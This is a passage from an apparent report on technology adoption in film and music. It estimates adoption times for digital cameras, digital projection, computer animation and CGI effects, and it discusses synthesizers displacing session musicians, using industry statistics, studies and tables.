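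The Pudding found that productions with budgets of $20 million or less were more likely to use digital cameras than expensive ones. But between 2015 and 2017, 6% of cheap productions still used only film, about the same share as among the most expensive. Using both formats was most common above $160 million, probably because it means paying for two ways of working.

Many filmmakers with very little money instead switched from film to videotape, first in standard definition and later in high definition. Follows found this in submissions to the Raindance Film Festival in London from 2002 to 2015. Cameras that record to files overtook film among submitted features in 2010 and among shorts in 2011, two or three years before digital overtook film in Hollywood. Tape was still the most common format among submissions in 2015.

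Whether these filmmakers were early or late adopters depends on the definition. Follows classifies cameras by what they record onto, so a camera with digital workings that records to a cassette counts as tape. The Raindance entrants moved away from celluloid well before Hollywood did, but most of them still hadn't switched in 2015 to the kind of camera Hollywood eventually chose.

Some of the most admired filmmakers still shoot on celluloid. In *Taking stock* (February 2025), Pennington wrote that film accounted for less than 5% of releases but could be counted on for over half of the Oscar nominees for cinematography. Filmmaker's *The 29 Features Shot, In Whole or In Part, on 35mm* lists 29 American releases for 2023, down from the magazine's count of about 64 for 2015. A forecaster who looked only at prize nominees would underestimate how widely the profession had adopted digital cameras.

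### Which directors switched first

Directors usually choose the camera format, so Goehring and colleagues used their choices to study who adopts a new tool early. They listed films released in the US from 1975 to 2018 and used the technical details on IMDb to classify by hand whether each film from 1995 onward was shot digitally, since almost no films were before then. They counted films that used both formats as digital. They then matched each film to its director's earlier work.

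The main analysis covers 3,766 film-director pairs from 1997 to 2009. It excludes animation and directors who had made ten or more films by 1999. A regression comparing films released in the same year estimates how the chance of using a digital camera changes with the number of features the director has already made.

Between 1997 and 2006, first-time directors used digital cameras about 10% of the time, roughly twice as often as directors with one or two earlier films and three times as often as those with more. In the regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in experience lowers the chance of using a digital camera by about two percentage points, a fifth of the average. The estimate shrinks by roughly 30% after controlling for genre and age rating but remains statistically significant.

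Most of the difference in digital camera use is between first-time directors and everyone else. When Goehring and colleagues grouped directors by experience in the regression, those with one earlier film were 4.6 percentage points less likely to use digital cameras than first-timers, those with two were 7.1 points less likely, and those with more than two, 4.5 points. Further experience made no consistent difference, although the raw comparison suggests that it did.

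The difference was also short-lived. It was close to zero before 2002, when hardly anyone shot digitally, and large between 2002 and 2006. After 2006 it fell back to near zero as experienced directors caught up.

Goehring and colleagues explain the pattern through career concerns, meaning how a decision affects a person's chances of future work. In their sample, 70% of directors never made a second film, and 85% made no more than two. A newcomer who makes a respectable film may still never make another, so a gamble with a small chance of a big success can be worth taking.

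In an example from Goehring and colleagues, a safe technology gives an even chance of earning 60 or nothing, and a risky one gives a 30% chance of earning 100 and otherwise nothing, so both earn 30 on average. A director who must earn 20 to be hired again has a 50% chance with the safe technology and a 30% chance with the risky one. If the director must earn 80, the safe technology gives no chance, and the risky one still gives 30%. Film directors face a high bar, while stock analysts face a low one, losing their jobs about 15% of the time in the studies the paper cites. Young analysts tend to copy their colleagues.

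The films' outcomes give some support for this. Returns on digital films varied more in most rating categories. First-time directors who shot digitally were less likely to make a second film, but more likely to have one in the top tenth for financial return. However, these directors chose their own cameras, and those who took the risk of shooting digitally may have differed from the others in ways that IMDb does not record.

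Studio pressure on junior directors to save money does not seem to explain why inexperienced directors were more likely to use digital cameras. If it did, the gap between them and experienced directors should have grown after 2006, when the savings grew, but it vanished. Well-known actors directing for the first time, who could presumably have resisted such pressure, were no less likely to shoot digitally than other first-time directors. Excluding films with budgets above $50 million hardly changed the results. Directors who had worked in camera or effects departments were about eight percentage points more likely to use digital cameras, but this did not account for the effect of inexperience.

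Risk-taking is harder to separate from the effort of learning a new system. An experienced director who changed to digital gave up years of practice with film, while a beginner had to learn one system or the other anyway. Both explanations predict that newcomers will switch first and that others will follow once the new tool is clearly better, and Goehring and colleagues accept that both may be true. Forecasters who survey established professionals will probably underestimate early use in a trade where newcomers must stand out to survive. In a trade with secure jobs, the pattern could reverse.

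### Why digital shooting waited for projectors

Digital cameras made shooting and editing cheaper from the start, but cinemas had film projectors. The producer had to transfer the finished picture to film, and the distributor had to print and ship copies to every cinema, so much of the saving did not materialize. Digital projection was a complement to digital cameras, as disk storage had been to digital editing, but without it digital shooting was still possible, though less worthwhile.

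Some directors adopted digital cameras before most cinemas had digital projectors. In 2008, about 21% of American releases used digital cameras, while only 14% of American screens were digital. One of that year's films to use them, *Slumdog Millionaire*, won the Oscar for cinematography.

Once cinemas had converted to digital projection, the cost of conversion shifted to producers who shot on film, because they now needed a digital file for release. More than half of American screens had converted by around the middle of 2011. Directors of films released in 2013, the year digital cameras overtook film, mostly chose their cameras around the end of 2011 or earlier. This timing fits the idea that projection had been holding back digital shooting, but it doesn't prove it, because cameras were also improving quickly in those years. Arri, a leading maker of film cameras, introduced its first digital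 model in 2005 and another in 2008 before its Alexa became the most common camera on Hollywood's biggest productions. Industry-wide figures can't show how much of the rise in digital shooting came from better cameras and how much from the new projectors.

### How the virtual print fee paid for the projectors

George Lucas and others introduced digital cinema projectors in 1999, at around $250,000 each. Distributors stood to save on prints and shipping, but cinema owners would have to pay for the machines, and audiences would hardly notice the change. In October 2003 there were only 80 digital cinemas in the US. In the review *Десятилетие коммерческого цифрового кино* (a decade of commercial digital cinema), Hancock (2009), an analyst at the research firm Screen Digest, counts 23 digital screens in North America in 2001 and 90 in 2004.

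The virtual print fee split the cost of digital projectors between distributors and cinemas. Each time a distributor supplied a film to a cinema as a digital copy, it paid a fee towards the projector, using part of what it saved on prints. Companies known as integrators signed agreements with the studios and organised the conversion of cinemas. Hancock lists Cinedigm, which had a target of 14,000 screens and the support of five studios. Another integrator, owned by the three largest American cinema chains, had a target of 20,000 screens.

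The number of digital screens in North America then rose sharply, from about 330 at the end of 2005 to over 16,000 at the end of 2010, according to *Pandora's Digital Box* (Bordwell, 2012), a book on the conversion. *Theatrical Market Statistics 2012* (MPAA, 2014), from the Hollywood studios' trade association, gives 15,483 for the end of 2010, a difference too small to matter here. The shares below come from the association's counts of American screens, with the last year from *Theatrical Market Statistics 2013* (MPAA, 2014).

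| End of year | Digital screens in the US | Share of all US screens |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 5,515 | 14% |
| 2009 | 7,418 | 19% |
| 2010 | 14,735 | 37% |
| 2011 | 25,621 | 65% |
| 2012 | 33,531 | 84% |
| 2013 | 36,802 | 93% |

The fee already existed when growth was slow in 2008 and 2009, so it was not enough on its own to complete the change. Hancock attributes much of the 2008 slowdown to the financial crisis. Owners also gained a new reason to convert, because digital projectors could show 3D films and cinemas could sell extra tickets for them. Scientific American reports that growth accelerated worldwide after *Avatar*. Of the 7,317 digital screens that American cinemas added in 2010, 4,568 could show 3D. In 2012 they added almost 8,000 digital screens, but fewer than 1,000 could show 3D, and by then owners were converting for other reasons.

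Theater owners eventually had little choice but to switch to digital projection. In March 2011 the president of the National Association of Theatre Owners warned members that film prints might be unavailable by the end of 2013, and Twentieth Century Fox announced that it would stop circulating them at the end of 2012. According to MPAA's *Theatrical Market Statistics 2015* (2016), only 1,109 of the 43,661 screens in the US and Canada still used film in 2015.

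The fee suited large distributors better than small ones. A studio sends out thousands of copies at once, while an independent distributor might move a few copies from cinema to cinema for months. Hancock found in 2009 that no independent distributor in Europe had yet signed a fee agreement with an integrator. Some governments helped to pay for conversion instead. Norway helped to convert all of its 420 commercial screens, and the UK Film Council helped to fund 250 screens in Britain, mainly in small and independent cinemas.

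Digital projection quickly absorbed the projectionist's work. Large reels that ran a whole film without a changeover had already let one or two people look after many screens. With digital projectors, the operator loaded a hard drive and arranged the programme on a monitor. Bordwell reports that the main chain in Madison, Wisconsin, converted in 2011 and dismissed its projectionists, and that thousands of others across the country lost their jobs or moved to maintenance.

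Bordwell also expected thousands of screens to close because their owners could not afford the equipment. The total number of American screens rose slightly between 2008 and 2013, from 38,834 to 39,783, but the number in venues with seven screens or fewer fell by about a fifth, from 9,091 to 7,156. That decline was steady, at a few hundred screens a year, and began before most cinemas had converted, so the cost of digital projectors can explain only part of it.

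### The 10–90 times

North America had 4,650 digital cinema screens at the end of 2007, about 11% of the total, and the American share passed 90% in the second half of 2013. That gives a 10–90 time of just under six years. A logistic curve fitted to the six American shares above gives 4.8 years, which is shorter because a smooth curve cannot reproduce the pause of 2008 and 2009. A fair estimate is five to six years, with 2011 as the crossover year.

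The data on digital cameras are more limited. Goehring and colleagues' series starts with 21% of releases shot digitally in 2008 and ends with a little over 94% in 2018. The odds of a film being shot digitally grew roughly 59-fold over that decade. At that rate, the 81-fold rise in odds from a 10% share to a 90% share would take 10.8 years, with digital cameras passing 10% around the end of 2005 and 90% in the second half of 2016.

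Over 90% of the top 200 films used digital cameras by 2016, which is consistent with that end date. The start date is less certain. The RED One alone was used on 10% of the top 100 films of 2009, so digital cameras as a whole must have reached that level by then. Even if they reached it only in 2009, the 10–90 time would be at least six or seven years. The best estimate is still about ten years, though it could be several years shorter.

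Digital cameras took around seven years to go from 10% to 50% adoption but only about three more to reach 90%, whereas a logistic curve would take equal times for both. This late acceleration would be expected if the missing complement arrived partway through, although better cameras would produce the same pattern.

Cinemas may have switched to digital faster than directors because fewer people had to agree. Three chains controlled over 16,000 of the roughly 39,000 American screens, and the studios could offer them one financial arrangement. A set date for the end of film prints then forced the remaining cinemas to switch. Directors decided film by film, and no one could set them a deadline. The speed of adoption could therefore depend as much on whether individuals or a few large companies make the decision as on the quality of the tool.

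The time to crossover again depends on the start event. Digital cameras overtook film in 2013, which was 26 years after *Julia and Julia*, 11 years after they reached the top 100 in 2002, and eight years after Arri's first digital camera in 2005. Film editors were using digital systems on a majority of films six years after Avid and Lightworks went on sale.

### Still photography

Still photographers also replaced film with digital sensors, but their switch is harder to place in the base rate. News photographers had no equivalent of the projector problem, because a newspaper could print a digital picture without its readers buying anything new. They also saved the time spent developing film. One would expect them to have switched as soon as the cameras were good and cheap enough.

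Measuring how fast news photographers switched to digital cameras requires yearly counts of working photographers or published pictures. Camera shipments are a poor substitute because amateurs buy most cameras, and new camera sales can be almost entirely digital while many professionals still use the film cameras they own. Without a count of professionals, news photography can go into the reference class as a successful adoption, but with no 10–90 time.

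Film crews used digital stills cameras as well as professional film cameras. Makeup, costume and continuity staff, who have to match an actor's appearance between shots taken weeks apart, switched from Polaroids to digital photographs, though Follows found no data on when that became normal. Some crews also shot parts of top-grossing films on Canon EOS cameras, which Follows describes as souped-up stills cameras. These cost from around £2,000, compared with from £20,000 for a Sony CineAlta, which was made for professional film work.

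## Computer-generated imagery in effects and animation

Computer-generated imagery (CGI) entered cinema through both live-action effects and animation. In live-action films, effects artists used it to add things the camera had not photographed, alongside or in place of models and puppets. In animation, studios used it to make whole features that artists would once have drawn by hand. Computer-made films became the majority of animated features in American cinemas in 2005. There is no comparable date for live-action effects, because there is no yearly count of the films that used CGI.

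### How *Tron*'s crew made its images

Disney's *Tron* (1982) was the first feature film to use computer images extensively. /Film's *Why TRON Was Disqualified From Being A Visual Effects Oscar Nominee* reports about 15 minutes of them, compared with about 40 seconds in *Star Wars*. Four companies shared the work. MAGI made the motorbikes known as light cycles and Triple-I made more intricate objects, each with its own software, according to *Looking back at how Tron pioneered digital filmmaking in 1982* (Roberts, 2025).

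The artists on *Tron* had no modelling software. The animator Bill Kroyer recalls in Film Stories' *Why Tron didn't get a VFX Oscar nomination in 1982* that they plotted every point of an object in three dimensions and typed the tables of numbers into a computer by hand. To make the object move, they had to render it in a new position for every frame, which at 24 frames per second comes to about 21,600 frames for fifteen minutes of film.

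The computers could not play those frames back as a moving picture. According to Flip the Media, a camera photographed each finished image off the screen, one frame at a time, and the animators often first saw the movement in a projection room.

Patterson (1982) reported in *The Making of Tron* that the film's crew had no practical way to combine computer images with actors, except when the computer supplied a simple background. The crew made the glow around the actors by hand. They filmed the actors in black and white, enlarged every frame onto at least two sheets of film, and photographed the sheets again with coloured light behind them. More than 200 people in Taiwan spent four months inking the sheets, working twelve hours a day, seven days a week. The film did not receive an Oscar nomination for its effects, and most of the effects the voters saw were made with these older methods.

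*Tron*'s makers lacked a complementary technology, just as early electronic editors lacked disk storage. They needed a way to scan photographed film into the computer, combine it with computer-generated images, and put the result back on film.

### From *Terminator 2* to routine use

By *Terminator 2* (1991), effects artists had digital compositing, which joins separate pictures inside a computer. Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), George Lucas's effects company, built a killer made of liquid metal and placed it in shots with live actors. Dennis Muren, who supervised the effects, told American Cinematographer that audiences were seeing two separate advances, the computer-built character and the compositing. Muren planned 45 to 50 shots, more than doubled the size of the department, and kept a conventional backup for almost everything in case the computer work failed.

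ILM's computer department was still tiny when it started work on *Terminator 2*, and it had to write tools for the film, including Make Sticky and Body Sock, according to befores & afters' *The tech of 'Terminator 2'* (2019). It could also buy some of its software. The conference record for ACM SIGGRAPH's *"Terminator 2" Computer Graphics Effects* lists Alias, RenderMan and Photoshop alongside ILM's own programs.

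For *Jurassic Park* (1993), the artists used commercial software at every main stage, modelling the dinosaurs in Alias, animating them in Softimage and producing the final images with RenderMan. Computer Graphics World's *The Jurassic Age* counts 52 computer-graphics shots and 75 workstations, and reports 150 in-house programs that extended and linked the commercial ones. The film had six minutes of computer-generated dinosaurs and nine of puppets.

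The production originally planned to use stop motion, in which animators move a model slightly between frames. Its animators kept a role because they helped build a jointed skeleton fitted with sensors. They posed it by hand as before, and ILM's software transferred the movements to the computer-generated dinosaurs.

Smithsonian Magazine describes a film industry that did not really trust computer graphics in 1993 and took years to adopt them. Visual-effects crews eventually grew large. Across 1,000 top films from 1994 to 2013, Follows found an average of 156 people credited in visual effects, against 55 in the camera and electrical departments together. In *Which film jobs are increasing and which are decreasing?*, a later study of 7,905 films, Follows found that the average 2018 release credited four times as many visual-effects workers as the average 2000 release.

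### Why effects are the hardest case to date

Screen time is a poor measure of CGI adoption, because computer imagery came to do much harder things between 1982 and 1993 even as some prominent films used less of it. *Tron* (1982) had about 15 minutes of computer imagery, *Terminator 2* (1991) had under five, and *Jurassic Park* (1993) had six. *Tron*'s images were mostly geometric objects in scenes of their own, while the liquid-metal killer in *Terminator 2* had to share a shot with people, and the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* had to pass for living animals while the camera moved. Filmmakers also used computers for changes that viewers were not supposed to notice, such as erasing the cables that held up the actors in *The Rocketeer* and *Hook* (both 1991).

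The date when CGI became common depends on what is counted. The share of films using any CGI would include a drama with one digitally erased wire, and would pass half fairly early. The share in which most shots contain computer imagery would pass half much later, if it ever has. Digital film editing was easier to date because the job stayed the same. An editor choosing shots on a computer in 1996 was doing what an editor with a Moviola had done, so the share of films edited digitally means the same thing from year to year.

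The idea of a crossover year also fits effects badly, since it assumes that an old tool and a new one compete for the same work. Physical and digital effects did compete to some extent. Follows reports in *How has the average Hollywood movie crew changed?* that physical special effects was the only department to shrink among the 200 highest-grossing films of each year from 1997 to 2016. But Follows judges that most digital effects are entirely new, with no physical version to replace.

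The share of films that use a technology can be a misleading measure of its adoption. Follows found that the proportion of films using previsualisation, a rough computer animation of a scene made before filming, hardly grew during the 2010s, while the number of people credited for it rose more than fourfold. Productions had gone from planning a couple of shots this way to planning long sequences or the entire film.

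Box-office records do not show what share of films used digital effects each year. The Numbers' *Box Office History for Animation/Live Action* lists only one to three films a year from 1995 to 1998, far too few to include every film with digital effects. Without a yearly share, a landmark film has to serve as evidence, and *Jurassic Park* is the natural choice. It shows that one expensive production working with the leading effects company could make computer-generated effects in 1993, but not what the median production was doing that year.

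To plot a meaningful adoption curve, a forecaster would have to choose one narrow task, such as wire removal or computer-generated creatures, and count the films that used it each year. Forecasts of generative AI have the same problem if "use" covers both cleaning up a single frame and generating a whole scene.

### Animated features from 1995 onward

Animation is easier to classify, because a feature's main technique is usually clear. *Toy Story*, which Pixar made and Disney released in November 1995, was the first feature animated entirely by computer. The shares below come from combining two tables on the box-office site The Numbers, *Box Office History for Digital Animation* and *Box Office History for Hand Animation*, and leave out stop-motion films.

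| Year | Digital films | Hand-drawn films | Digital share of films | Digital share of ticket revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 | 8 | 11% | 43% |
| 1996 | 1 | 6 | 14% | 20% |
| 1997 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 1998 | 3 | 9 | 25% | 42% |
| 1999 | 3 | 10 | 23% | 39% |
| 2000 | 5 | 10 | 33% | 39% |
| 2001 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 80% |
| 2002 | 5 | 13 | 28% | 39% |
| 2003 | 4 | 15 | 21% | 56% |
| 2004 | 6 | 10 | 38% | 85% |
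| 2005 | 8 | 6 | 57% | 95% |
| 2006 | 18 | 3 | 86% | 95% |
| 2007 | 17 | 1 | 94% | over 99% |
| 2008 | 18 | 3 | 86% | over 99% |
| 2009 | 20 | 3 | 87% | 91% |
| 2010 | 17 | 5 | 77% | 99% |

The digital share of films was 68% in 2011 and 2012, 80% in 2013, 72% in 2014 and 62% in 2015. It was 90% in 2016, 85% in 2017, 78% in 2018, 90% in 2019 and 96% in 2020. It was then 92% in 2021, 93% in 2022, 91% in 2023, 78% in 2024 and 83% in 2025.

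Digital animated films overtook hand-drawn ones in number in 2005. By revenue, digital films led in 2001, fell behind in 2002, and have led every year since 2003. Revenue is the weaker guide to what studios were doing, since one hit can change which type leads. In 2003, *Finding Nemo* alone earned $340 million in North America, more than all 15 hand-drawn films combined.

The counts have several flaws. They include any film that sold tickets during the year, so the single digital film of 1996 is *Toy Story*, which was still in cinemas. They also include foreign films and reissues, which is why hand-drawn films seem to recover after 2010. *The Simpsons Movie* (2007) is missing from the hand-drawn table, and The Numbers' *Digital Animation* lists *Grave of the Fireflies*, a hand-drawn Japanese film from 1988, as digital. These flaws do not affect the 2005 date. That year the only hand-drawn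 feature from an American studio to open widely was *Pooh's Heffalump Movie*, while *Robots*, *Madagascar* and *Chicken Little* were all digital.

The flaws matter more for the 10–90 time. Taken literally, the table shows the digital share of films passing 10% in 1995 and 90% in 2007, 12 years later. Adding *The Simpsons Movie* to the hand-drawn column lowers the 2007 share to 89%, and the share then does not clearly exceed 90% until 2020. The steep part of the curve is more reliable. The digital share rose from 21% in 2003 to 86% in 2006, and a logistic curve rising at that rate would take a little over four years to go from 10% to 90%.

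The boundary between hand-drawn and computer animation has blurred. In *Beauty and the Beast* (1991), Disney's drawn characters danced in a computer-rendered ballroom. *The Animation Transformer* (2021) reports that artists now draw most hand-drawn animation on digital tablets or scan it from pencil drawings, then colour it on screen. The hand-drawn column therefore counts films whose characters artists drew frame by frame, usually with considerable help from software.

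### What happened to the hand-drawn departments

The change to computer animation came at the end of a hiring boom. Disney had 125 animation employees in 1985 and 1,500 by 1995, according to *The '50s through the '90s*, a history from The Animation Guild, the Hollywood animators' union. The staff had reached 2,200 by 1998. After *The Lion King* (1994), rival studios opened their own animation departments and bid for Disney's artists.

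Disney began cutting jobs in 2001, and executives blamed falling profits and high labour costs. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney Plans Big Cuts in Feature Animation* reported that only 38 of the 71 animators in Burbank would keep their jobs after *Treasure Planet*, and that everyone would have to take a pay cut of 30% to 50% when their contracts ended. Animation World Network's *Disney Feature Animation Cuts More Than 250 Jobs* notes that the company also closed Secret Lab, its visual-effects division, at the end of that year, with the loss of 300 jobs. The first losses therefore cannot all be attributed to computers replacing hand drawing.

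In March 2002 Disney announced up to 265 more layoffs. Its animation president, Thomas Schumacher, told the Los Angeles Times that the studio would keep making both hand-drawn and computer-animated films and would spend $1 million on retraining, or about $1,000 for each of the 1,000 people it planned to keep.

The promise lasted 13 months, until April 2003, when a new head of animation, David Stainton, told more than 525 employees that Disney would stop making hand-drawn features for the foreseeable future. Those who wanted to learn computer animation could join a six-month course, according to Taipei Times (2005). Stainton's superiors had asked for contemporary computer-animated comedies, which one Disney executive took to mean films more like *Shrek*.

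*Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) says Disney abandoned drawn animation after *Brother Bear* and *Home on the Range* failed, but both films opened after Stainton announced the change. Rivals' hits are a better explanation. After closing its Paris and Tokyo studios, Disney closed its Florida studio in January 2004, putting about 250 people out of work. By the time *Chicken Little* was in production, the animation division had lost about two-thirds of its jobs. DreamWorks released its last hand-drawn feature in 2003.

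A few executives could thus end hand-drawn features at the largest studios within a couple of years, much as three chains could convert a large part of America's cinema screens. The results took time to reach audiences, and *Chicken Little*, the first film under Disney's new policy, came out two and a half years after the announcement.

Some artists moved to computer-generated work. The union trained 800 members in programs such as Photoshop and Maya, according to Animation World Network's *From Pencils to Pixels*, and DreamWorks gave skilled animators with no computer experience more than ten weeks of intensive teaching. Learning the software took less time than becoming comfortable with it, which often took a year or more of work.

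How well people's skills transferred depended on their old job. Frank Gladstone, who ran artistic development at DreamWorks, said background painters did well as lighters because they had always decided how light fell on a scene. Some clean-up artists, whose careful drawing had kept them from becoming animators, found animation jobs once drawing no longer mattered. Artists who had drawn flames and rain struggled because computer effects involved a lot of programming. Gladstone also said some people had to change careers. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 800 found computer work, and the accounts of the training come from the people who provided it.

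Hand-drawn animation soon became hard to bring back. Disney had to outsource the drawn scenes in *Enchanted* (2007). When it returned to hand-drawn features with *The Princess and the Frog* (2009), the directors were not sure they had enough animation desks. They did only because a manager had hidden some after being told to get rid of them, according to Film Stories' *How Hollywood movie studios abandoned hand drawn animation at speed*.

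### Time to majority

| Transition | Start event | Year | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | *Tron* | 1982 | *Jurassic Park*, 1993 (landmark, no share data) | 11 |
| Effects | *Terminator 2* | 1991 | *Jurassic Park*, 1993 (landmark, no share data) | 2 |
| Animation | *Tron* | 1982 | Majority of animated features, 2005 | 23 |
| Animation | *Toy Story* | 1995 | Majority of animated features, 2005 | 10 |

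The two-year figure for effects is only the gap between two films with effects by the same company, so it should not go into a base rate as an adoption time. The 11-year figure is best treated as a minimum (a censored duration), since most productions had probably not reached that point in 1993.

For animation, the more useful measure of adoption time is the ten years from the first computer-animated feature. Digital editing spread much faster, taking three years to go from the first digitally edited Hollywood features to a majority. Counting from the first product on sale is harder because studios wrote so much of their own animation software. Alias was on sale by 1991 at the latest, so that method gives at least 14 years.

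### Whether CGI raised budgets

The usual complaint about CGI is that it made films more expensive when it should have made them cheaper. The average budget of a computer-animated film in The Numbers' records rose from $30 million in 1995 to $126 million in 2010. Adjusted for the rise in ticket prices of about 80%, the 1995 average is about $54 million in 2010 prices, so budgets still more than doubled. The average had fallen to $63 million by 2025, although the later lists contain many more small and foreign films.

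Hand-drawn films had also become expensive before computers took over. *Tarzan* (1999) cost over $150 million, according to the Los Angeles Times, and competition for artists had pushed an experienced animator's weekly pay from $1,500 to nearly $3,000. Comparisons of films from the same years do not show clearly which method cost more. In 2002, the computer-animated *Ice Age* cost about $59 million and the mainly hand-drawn *Treasure Planet* about $140 million, but in 2001 the computer-animated *Monsters, Inc.* cost $115 million and *Atlantis* $90 million. These figures do not show that computers made animation expensive.

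For live-action effects, the complaint has more support. Six people worked for six months on the computer effects in *The Abyss* (1989) and produced 75 seconds of film, according to Far Out's *The Story Behind The Shot*. For *Terminator 2*, 35 people worked for ten months on less than five minutes of footage. If everyone worked full time, that is about half a person-month per second of effects footage for *The Abyss* and at least 1.2 for *Terminator 2*. The tools improved in those two years, but the shots became more ambitious by a larger margin.

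Film crews also grew between 1997 and 2016, from an average of 350 credited people per top-200 film to 620. Post-production credits rose by 129%, against 53% for planning and shooting, and visual effects grew more than any other department. Credits are an imperfect guide to cost because someone who worked for a day counts the same as someone who stayed for months, but a crew that much larger is unlikely to have been cheaper.

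Producers of big-budget films seem to have spent whatever CGI saved on more elaborate images, just as directors who edited on computers had begun shooting more footage. CGI also let people make features they could not otherwise have afforded. *Hoodwinked!* (2005), one of the first independently financed computer-animated features, cost about $8 million. The Latvian director Gints Zilbalodis made *Flow* (2024) with Blender, a free program that BFI's *2024* describes as increasingly popular for low-budget films.

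## Synthesizers and Auto-Tune

Synthesizers and Auto-Tune both became standard, and people often cite them as proof that musicians object to a new tool and then adopt it anyway. But nobody seems to have counted the recordings made with either tool each year, so forecasters cannot draw adoption curves like those for cameras or animated films. The evidence on synthesizers consists of sales figures, press reports and one union survey. There is even less evidence on Auto-Tune, because engineers mostly set it so that listeners won't notice it.

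### From the Moog to the DX7

In analog synthesizers of the 1960s and 1970s, an oscillator produces a steady repeating wave, a filter removes some of its overtones, and an envelope generator sets how quickly each note gets louder and fades. With these controls, a musician can imitate a flute or make a sound that no acoustic instrument produces.

Bob Moog's first instruments, from the mid-1960s, were sets of separate modules that the player connected with cables. They were bulky and too expensive for most musicians. Wendy Carlos made the Moog name famous in 1968 with the album *Switched-On Bach*. Session players wanted a compact instrument to take to recording dates, according to Mix, a magazine for recording engineers, so Moog put the modules they asked for most into one case that needed no cables.

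The Minimoog appeared at an audio engineering convention in 1970, priced at $1,200, though the instrument retailer Sweetwater gives the original price as $1,495. The Henry Ford's *MiniMoog Model D Synthesizer, 1980-1981*, a museum record, describes it as the first synthesizer sold in retail music stores and puts sales at about 12,000 by 1981.

The Minimoog played one note at a time, so it could play a solo or a bass line but not the chords of a string section. Roland's Jupiter-8, released in 1981, could play eight notes at once but cost more than $5,000. In 1983 manufacturers introduced MIDI, the Musical Instrument Digital Interface, which lets one keyboard or computer control instruments from different makers. MIDI carries instructions about which key to play, when and how hard, and each instrument then makes its own sound. With MIDI, one person could program several parts and play them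 back together.

Yamaha's DX7 came out a few months later. It calculated its sounds digitally by frequency modulation, in which one wave rapidly varies the frequency of another. John Chowning had discovered the method at Stanford University, and Yamaha spent nearly a decade developing it after buying a licence in the mid-1970s, according to Mix. In August 1983 a British reviewer called the DX7 "ridiculously cheap" at £1,299, according to MusicRadar's *The Yamaha DX7 was the most important release in synth history*. Most players found it very hard to program, but they seldom needed to because it came with ready-made brass, string and electric piano sounds.

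| Year | Instrument | Notes at once | US price | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Minimoog | 1 | $1,200 or $1,495 | About 12,000 |
| 1981 | Roland Jupiter-8 | 8 | $5,295 | No figure found |
| 1983 | Yamaha DX7 | 16 | $1,995 | 150,000 to 200,000 |

American consumer prices in 1983 were about two and a half times their 1970 level, so in real terms the DX7 cost between half and two-thirds as much as the Minimoog had. Yamaha stopped making the DX7 in 1986. Even on the lower sales figure, Yamaha sold at least 30 times as many DX7s a year as Moog had sold Minimoogs.

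These figures show when synthesizers became cheap, but not what share of professionals used one, because many buyers were amateurs or played in garage bands. Camera shipments can't measure adoption by news photographers for the same reason. A better measure could be the share of each year's hits that contain the DX7's factory sounds, which are recognisable on a record. This would give a minimum for the share of hits that used any synthesizer.

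### The players whom synthesizers replaced

The people who adopted synthesizers were often not the people whose work changed. A producer or keyboard player bought the instrument, and a violinist got fewer calls. The share of session musicians who played synthesizers could therefore have stayed low even as the instrument greatly changed session work. Studio keyboard players are the closest comparison for forecasting how many people in an occupation will use a tool. The effect on string and horn players is evidence about lost work.

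Advertising and other commercial music seems to have changed early. In November 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's *Synthesizers* asked why anyone would hire six horn players and a drummer when one synthesizer and a drum machine could do the job. Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, reported in 1986 that advertising agencies and studios no longer had to hire full bands or orchestras for jingles and soundtracks. By 1988, studio and pit musicians were complaining that machines were taking their jobs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines behind the music*. *How Synthesizers Cost Jobs in the Early 80s*, by the radio station Q107, covers the Musicians' Union's call in London in May 1982 for a ban on synthesizers and concludes that many players did lose out. None of these sources gives a number for the jobs lost.

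A survey by Local 802, the New York musicians' union, found 40% fewer players on recording contracts for the period 1983 to 1984, according to *The only thing constant is change* (Pawlo, 2024). Pawlo, a woodwind player and former recording representative for the union, links the drop to samplers, which are keyboards that play back recordings of real instruments.

A 40% drop would be very large, but the figure is weak evidence. Pawlo gives it forty years later in an opinion piece, without saying which years the survey compared or how many contracts it covered. Samplers also still had list prices in the thousands of dollars then. If the drop happened within a year, some of it probably had other causes, such as work moving to studios without union contracts.

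Recording studios were under pressure too. In the Los Angeles Times article *Record Studios Face the Music* (1988), one Los Angeles studio operator said that average net profit had fallen from 22% to 10% at best. Operators blamed computerized music as well as expensive equipment, smaller record company budgets and the hundreds of home studios that rock stars and producers had built.

The clearest case of replacement is the Broadway musical *Grand Hotel*, which opened with eight string players on top of the 18 musicians that the union contract required. The producers later replaced the eight with one synthesizer player to save money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Strike Out the Band?* (1991). This cut the orchestra from 26 players to 19, a loss of just over a quarter of the jobs. The new player also belonged to the union, so a count of members who used synthesizers would have risen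 by one.

Other productions in the same report used synthesizers during labor disputes. The Washington Opera, in a dispute with its musicians, performed *Don Carlo* with two pianos and a synthesizer, and the Long Beach Civic Light Opera staged *Hello, Dolly!* with 11 players, two of them on keyboards. These companies used synthesizers to keep a show open without an agreement, so the cases are weak evidence of what they would have chosen otherwise. Several Hollywood film studios had meanwhile gone back to traditional instruments.

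Broadway orchestras have shrunk greatly since the 1940s, and synthesizers account for only some of the decline. *Oklahoma!* opened in 1943 with 28 players, according to Playbill's *Everything Old is New Again*. BroadwayWorld's *Where Did the Big Broadway Bands Go* (2025) finds a median of 10 in the 78 new musicals that have begun performances since *Hamilton*. Rock and pop scores need guitars and drums more than a string section, and producers have also cut orchestras as other costs rose.

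Package deals gave television composers a financial reason to use synthesizers. In such a deal, as the composer Dennis McCarthy described it to Burlingame (1995) in *Ensemble Blues*, the composer receives one fee and pays for the music out of it, so hiring each violinist reduces the composer's own earnings. Another composer, Mark Snow, said that a single live musician could save a synthesizer score. Under a package deal, a composer who preferred the sound of an orchestra might still use a synthesizer for most of the parts.

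Two broader statistics about musicians' employment are even harder to interpret because neither measures how many players synthesizers replaced. *The Viability of the American Federation of Musicians in the 21st Century* (Weissman, 2019) reports that the union's membership has fallen by more than 75% since the 1980s, but people leave unions for many reasons. Hypebot's *LA Studio Musicians Feeling the Strain of Runaway Recordings* reports that session wages in Los Angeles fell by 68% over 15 years, to $15.5 million in 2013. Musicians there blamed recording work that had moved elsewhere, and the decline began in the late 1990s, long after synthesizers had become common.

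### The work that synthesizers created

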